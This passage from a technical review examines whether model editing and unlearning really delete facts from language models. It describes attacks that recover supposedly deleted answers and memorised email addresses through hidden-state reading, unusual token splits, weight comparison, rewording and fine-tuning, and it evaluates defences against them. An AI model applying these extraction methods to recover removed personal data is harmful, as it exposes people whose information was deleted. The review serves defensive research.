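Most of this evidence comes from Error Injection edits. Empty Response also pushes one reply to a very high probability, so "dummy" could outweigh "Spain" just as "Sweden" could. This explanation fits Fact Erasure less well, because that method has no new answer to amplify and may instead weaken the signal for "Spain".

The extraction results also differ by objective, so the objectives should not be treated as interchangeable. After ROME edits on CounterFact, reading GPT-J's middle layers recovered nearly every answer with Error Injection but far fewer with the two deletion objectives, Empty Response and Fact Erasure, and some of those may have been lucky guesses. There is good evidence, then, that edits inserting a false answer suppress the original fact, and at least some deletion edits probably do the same. It is unknown how many facts deletion edits erase,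 and repeating the reversal experiments on them would help answer this.

### Splitting the same text into different tokens

A tokenizer normally splits a text in one standard way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. For example, a model that treats "Madrid" as one token may also have tokens for "Mad" and "rid". Editing methods compute the subject's key from the standard split, and testers nearly always use that split too.

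Baser, Nawal and colleagues (*The Tokens Remember*, 2026) tested 30 random alternative splits of each prompt after an edit. On average, 38.6% of them brought back the old answer. The average covers five models, six datasets and six methods, including MEMIT but not ROME. For Locate-then-Unlearn, a method meant to remove knowledge rather than replace it, the rates ranged from 27% to 59%. This is some of the more direct evidence that the problem isn't limited to edits that insert a false answer.

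An unusual split can confuse even an unedited model, so the rate of right answers before the edit matters. In one experiment with MEMIT on Llama 3, 70.1% of the alternative splits gave the right answer before the edit and 43.8% still gave it afterwards. The edit worked on the standard split but cut the rate on alternative splits by only a little more than a third.

Baser and colleagues also built an attack that uses the edited model's hidden states to choose promising ways to split the text into tokens. It doesn't need the original model or the old answer. The old answer was the attack's most frequent candidate for 60.9% of the edited facts and among the top five for 74.5%. The attacker must be able to feed tokens directly to the model, which is easy with downloaded weights but not through a service that accepts only text and splits it in the standard way.

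### Comparing the weights before and after

Publishing an edited model can also reveal what its developer wanted to delete, because an attacker can identify the edited subjects from the difference between the old and new weights. Sun and colleagues identified nearly all the subjects of MEMIT edits on Llama 3 from a list of 2,000 candidates, and expanding the list to 10 million names lowered recall by no more than 3%. They also identified every subject they edited with ROME, but they tested only five single edits for each model and dataset.

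The edit also reveals which question was edited, because it makes the model unusually certain of its reply to that prompt. Sun and colleagues ranked 1,000 candidate prompts by how much more certain the model had become. After 100 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the edited prompt was among the top 20 for 94% of the subjects in Llama 3. An attacker can then ask the unedited model that question. The full attack recovered 74% of the original answers in Llama 3 within 20 tries, and 78% in GPT-J. On zsRE, it recovered 42% in Llama 3 and 62% in GPT-J.

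Unlike the reversals, this attack doesn't show whether the edited model still holds the fact, since the answer comes from the old weights. It matters when people have already downloaded those weights, because the new release reveals which of the old model's many facts someone wanted to remove. The attack doesn't always require access to the weights. Comparing only the outputs of the two Llama 3 models identified 96% of the subjects in batches of ten MEMIT edits, but 68% in batches of 100.

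### Why does rewording work?

Sun and colleagues found that a subject's key barely changes with the wording of the question. This seems to count against one possible explanation for why a reworded question brings back the old answer, which is that the new wording changes the key, so that its share s of the planned change falls below 1.

Their evidence on this point is limited to ten famous people, such as Albert Einstein and Marie Curie, and ten sentence templates in one model. They also measured cosine similarity, which can be high even if s is low. For example, if C is the 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, the keys k∗ = (10, 1) and k = (10, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but an s of only 0.5. The two keys agree in the direction that ordinary text uses heavily, and C⁻¹ gives that direction little weight. A small change in wording could therefore weaken an edit considerably.

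For some rewordings, however, the key can't be the cause. "The Autonomous University of Madrid is located in the country of" starts with the same words as the original prompt, and later words can't affect the key. The edit therefore still makes its full change, so if "Spain" returns, the cause must be later in the model's computation. One possibility is that ROME fitted v∗ to the ending "is in", and a different ending leads attention to use other information about the university.

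In the MEMIT experiment by Baser and colleagues, the alternative token splits that brought back the old answer tended to produce hidden states closer to those from the standard split than the splits that gave the new answer did. If a simple mismatch between keys were the cause, we would expect the opposite. A mismatch does seem more likely with alternative splits, because they change the subject's own tokens.

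Researchers could test this explanation by computing s for each rewording and each split, and checking whether the old answer returns mainly when s is low. If it also returns when s is close to 1, the leak arises in the later layers, and a better estimate of the subject's key would not stop it.

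## Stronger edits, their cost, and the alternatives

When an edit only has to change the final output, the middle layers can still retrieve the old answer. Patil and colleagues therefore designed three stricter objectives for v∗, keeping the ROME and MEMIT updates otherwise unchanged.

### Three stronger objectives

The Head Projection defence tries to keep the old answer off the attacker's list of candidates. At each of a set of layers L, it compares the answer's logit lens probability, D_answer, with that of the k-th most probable token, D_k. It then minimises

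(1/|L|) Σ max(0, D_answer − D_k + m)

where the sum runs over the layers in L and m is a margin. A layer's term reaches zero once the answer is at least m less probable than the k-th token.

The Max-Entropy defence maximises the entropy (−Σ p log p over the vocabulary) of the logit lens probabilities at each layer, which makes them as even as possible. If all tokens are about equally probable, the attacker's top four are close to random picks. This objective doesn't use the old answer.

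The Input Rephrasing defence applies Fact Erasure to the original prompt and five machine-written paraphrases at the same time.

The table gives the percentage of deleted answers that each attack recovered from GPT-J with 20 candidates. It also gives the accuracy lost on neighbouring questions, except for zsRE, which has no such questions. Fact Erasure is there for comparison.

| Method and dataset | Objective | Head Projection | Probability Delta | Input Rephrasing | Neighbourhood loss (points) |
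|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | Fact Erasure | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 8.7 |
| ROME, CounterFact | Head Projection defence | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 6.4 |
| ROME, CounterFact | Max-Entropy | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 6.3 |
| ROME, CounterFact | Paraphrases | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | Fact Erasure | 39.2 | 46.2 | 34.1 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | Head Projection defence | 19.4 | 38.3 | 42.8 | 3.4 |
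| MEMIT, CounterFact | Max-Entropy | 34.2 | 39.0 | 50.8 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | Paraphrases | 56.0 | 61.5 | 41.9 | 3.5 |
| ROME, zsRE | Fact Erasure | 41.4 | 43.8 | 15.6 | – |
| ROME, zsRE | Head Projection defence | 31.3 | 56.8 | 18.5 | – |
| ROME, zsRE | Max-Entropy | 2.9 | 2.4 | 18.5 | – |
| ROME, zsRE | Paraphrases | 84.8 | 84.8 | 29.1 | – |

With ROME, Max-Entropy nearly stops both attacks on the hidden states, including Probability Delta, which it was not designed to stop. On zsRE, Head Projection's success falls from 41.41% to 2.86%, a drop of 38.6 points, although the paper prints 39.5.

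This success doesn't extend to every method and model. With MEMIT, Head Projection still recovers 34% of the CounterFact answers. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, Probability Delta recovers 41% after Max-Entropy, the same as after Fact Erasure. In Llama-2, Max-Entropy keeps the success rate of both whitebox attacks below 5%, but rephrasing still succeeds 53% of the time and accuracy on neighbouring questions falls by 17 points.

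The test also favoured the defender, because in GPT-J the two whitebox defences cover layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28, which include every layer the attacks read. An attacker who responded by reading layers 10 to 15, or by using a different lens, might do better.

Someone who has the weights can also reword the question, so an edit protects only as well as it resists the best available attack. On CounterFact, the best attack succeeds 28% of the time against Max-Entropy with ROME and 25% against Fact Erasure, so Max-Entropy is no improvement. It does much better than Fact Erasure on zsRE, where the rates are 19% and 44%.

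### Why editing on paraphrases failed

The Input Rephrasing defence worked only when the attacker used exactly the same paraphrases as the edit. In GPT-J it never beat the best ordinary objective against rewording, and with ROME it made the hidden states much easier to read. More aggressive edits reduced the attack's success, but they also lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on random questions and 27.8 points on neighbouring ones.

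One possible reason is that ROME still writes a single vector at the subject's last token. That vector now has to suppress "Spain" for six different sentence endings, and a compromise may not work well for any of them. The edits on zsRE were also weaker than usual, with a Rewrite Score of 80.6.

### Deleting memorised email addresses

REVS, Ashuach and colleagues' method, works from the columns of W instead of searching for a v∗. The MLP's output Wk is a sum of these columns, each weighted by one entry of k. Multiplying a column by U, as the logit lens does with a hidden state, shows which tokens that column promotes.

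For each token it deletes, REVS picks columns that are highly active on the prompt and strongly promote the token. It lowers the token's score in each of these columns and converts the scores back into a column with the pseudoinverse of U. The conversion is approximate, so REVS repeats both steps until the token's rank is close to a target, which for GPT-J is about 37,500th out of 50,400. It edits up to 30 columns per layer. It targets only the two rarest tokens of each address, because an attacker needs the whole address.

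The experiment used 288 email addresses that GPT-J had memorised from its training data. Each deleted token's score is its rank among the model's predictions, capped at 100, and each address gets the higher score of its two deleted tokens. The attack columns use the same scale and report the score from the least protected layer. A higher score means better protection.

| Method | Deletion score | Other addresses still reproduced (%) | Logit lens attack | Delta attack | Perturbation attack |
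|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 100 | 0 | 83.8 | 44.2 |
| MEMIT | 88.2 | 58.1 | 79.6 | 86.2 | 77.1 |
| Head Projection defence | 82.6 | 75.6 | 82.6 | 81.8 | 75.9 |
| Max-Entropy defence | 34.6 | 57.9 | 35.0 | 87.9 | 67.7 |
| REVS | 97.2 | 69.0 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 82.6 |

REVS beats MEMIT on every measure, but its lead under the logit lens attack is within the variation between runs. The Delta attack, a version of Probability Delta, already did poorly on the unedited model, so REVS's score of 87.1 against it is weak evidence that the edit helped. The Head Projection defence comes close to REVS overall and preserves more of the other addresses.

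After REVS, GPT-J could no longer reproduce nearly a third of the addresses it was supposed to keep. This suggests that similar memorised text the developer wants to keep is also at risk, even if nobody minds losing private addresses. The trade-off was different in Llama 3, where REVS hid the deleted addresses slightly less well than MEMIT (59.7 against 63.6) but preserved 66% of the other addresses, compared with 25% for MEMIT.

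These tests used the original training text as the prompt and did not try reworded prompts for the email addresses. Edited models also sometimes replied with a different, plausible address for the same person. A developer should check that such a replacement isn't a second real address.

### Removing the old output from a layer

In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to remove the original representation instead of outweighing it. They replace the weight matrix W with DW, choosing D so that mᵀD = 0, where m is the edited layer's original MLP output for the fact. They also fit D so that the fact's key leads to a neutral reply and other keys keep roughly their old outputs.

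Because mᵀD = 0, mᵀDWk = 0 for every key k, whereas ROME's constraint applies only to k∗. The MLP in that layer therefore can't write anything along m, however the attacker words the prompt or splits it into tokens. But no other input can use that direction either, and each further fact removes another direction. The closed-form version is therefore meant for small numbers of facts, and there is a gradient-based variant for larger batches.

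Even so, an output orthogonal to m can contain the answer. For example, if m = (3, 1) and the second coordinate promotes "Spain", the vector (−1, 3) is orthogonal to m but promotes "Spain" three times as strongly. Fitting the output to a neutral reply makes such an extreme case unlikely, but orthogonality alone doesn't prove that the fact was erased. The fact may also remain in layers that the method doesn't edit.

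### Deleting many facts

Developers usually have more than one fact to delete. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the most favourable evidence for editing in this case. It used refusals as the target replies and compared five editing methods with four standard unlearning methods. The most successful editing methods were AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that restricts the update to directions with little effect on other knowledge, and WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate set of weights.

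Researchers deleted 40 real-world facts from Llama-2-7B and measured what share of the words in the correct answer still appeared in the model's replies. The share was 82% before deletion.

| Method | Deleted facts (%) | Deleted facts, reworded (%) | Facts to keep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 8 | 14 | 69 |
| WISE | 28 | 46 | 76 |
| Gradient Difference | 30 | 42 | 62 |
| ROME | 1 | 1 | 4 |

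Gradient Difference is a standard unlearning method that trains the model to do worse on the deleted facts while maintaining its performance on others. AlphaEdit clearly beat it in Llama-2, but not in Mistral-7B, where Gradient Difference reduced the overlap on deleted facts to zero and kept 52% on the others. AlphaEdit left 26% and kept 66%, while WISE left 5% and kept only 13%. The gradient methods also tended to do better on facts the model had learned in fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

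ROME's low scores on the deleted facts don't show that deletion worked, because 40 edits in a row had wrecked the model. Li and colleagues reduced the number of edits by joining several questions into one prompt and editing them together. This works for deletion, where many questions can share the reply "I don't know", but not for ordinary editing. With five questions per prompt, 80 deletions took only 16 edits. On a combined score, where 1 means that the model is either useless or unchanged and 2 is perfect, ROME then reached 1.62, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64 and slightly above Gradient Difference's 1.60.

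All these tests measured only outputs, so they don't show whether the hidden states still reveal the answers. WISE in particular leaves the original weights in place, so anyone with the model's files could bypass the added weights and get the old answers back.

### Defences against newer attacks

Sun and colleagues hide which subjects were edited by mixing the keys of unrelated real subjects into the update. This pushes the edited subjects well down the attacker's ranking, but too strong a mixture ruins the edit. Baser and colleagues defend against prompts whose text is split into tokens differently. They find a split that still reveals the old answer, run MEMIT on it, and repeat. Four rounds cut the share of splits that reveal the answer from 32% to 4%, but multiplied the side effects on related facts by 8.6.

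The same researchers exclude fine-tuning from their main study, partly because it causes too much collateral damage, but by their own figures it looks better than repeated MEMIT editing. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share of revealing splits to 8%, with 5.2 times the side effects of a single MEMIT edit. Three rounds of MEMIT reduced it to 9%, with 6.7 times the side effects. At this level of robustness, editing may lose the precision that was its main advantage.

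### Does gradient-based unlearning remove more?

Gradient-based methods can change many more weights than ROME does, so they might be expected to reach copies of a fact that an edit misses. Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning test, which retrains a model on some deleted facts and checks whether others return, gives a discouraging answer. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), they applied it to three approaches:

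- gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text
- RMU, which disrupts the model's hidden states on the unwanted topic
- training on false answers, the gradient-based counterpart of Error Injection

When unlearning preserved performance on other tasks, the test recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, whichever method was used, so most of that knowledge was still in the weights.

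Newer work has not overturned this. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to mid-2026 on gradient ascent, methods that estimate the influence of individual training examples, and methods that update only selected weights, including model editing. They conclude that none of these makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the data. A developer who finds ROME inadequate can't assume that a gradient-based method will do better, and should test both with the same attacks.

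### Leaving the data out of training

A model can't memorise a phone number that was never in its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pretraining data can safeguard models with public weights because it resists tampering. After editing or unlearning, by contrast, further training may only have to uncover knowledge that the model already has.

The effect of filtering depends heavily on what a developer filters and when. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after reducing the model's offensive hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before it released the weights.

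Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. But Maier describes the model as built on the same base as its predecessor, with most of the changes made in the later stages of training. If so, the filtering probably didn't affect what the base model learned in pretraining, so the case is a weak test of leaving data out altogether.

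Hacking is also a skill, which a model can partly build from general programming knowledge, whereas it can't work out a random phone number from general ability. Filtering should therefore work better for arbitrary personal details than for skills, or for facts like "Spain" that the question itself suggests. The main drawback of filtering is that a person may ask for deletion long after training has ended. The developer can then leave the data out of the next model's training set, but still has to do something about the current model.

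### Who has the weights

If users can reach a model only through an interface that accepts and returns text, they can't read its hidden states, choose unusual token splits or compare its weights with an older version. The main remaining threat is reworded prompts. In GPT-J with ROME, Fact Erasure resists these somewhat better than Max-Entropy does, so the best defence against whitebox attacks isn't necessarily the best choice for a hosted model. The operator can also filter replies, limit repeated queries and correct an edit when someone discovers a leak. An interface that offers fine-tuning or returns token probabilities gives an attacker more ways to extract the information.

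Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't enforce any of these additional protections. An attacker can combine all the methods above, take as long as they like and use techniques invented after the developer tested the edit. A corrected release doesn't remove copies already downloaded, and comparing the two versions may reveal what the developer wanted to hide. Editing the model before its first release, and never publishing the original, at least prevents that comparison.

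### What European privacy law asks

Access to the model also matters legally. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. It says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities should judge claims of anonymity case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

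- that someone could directly extract personal data about people in the training set, including by probabilistic means
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or not

The assessment has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used". For a model with public weights, I think these plausibly include the logit lens and fine-tuning, since both are well known and need no special access. The EDPB's mention of probabilistic extraction suggests that finding the answer on a short list of candidates could count as extraction, even if the attacker can't tell which candidate is right. In that case, a low probability for the answer on the original prompt would be poor evidence of anonymity.

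This standard applies to the whole model, so deleting one person's address doesn't make a model anonymous if it still reveals other people's. Even if the model fails the standard, the developer may have met that person's request. The opinion dates from December 2024, so anyone relying on it should check for later guidance.
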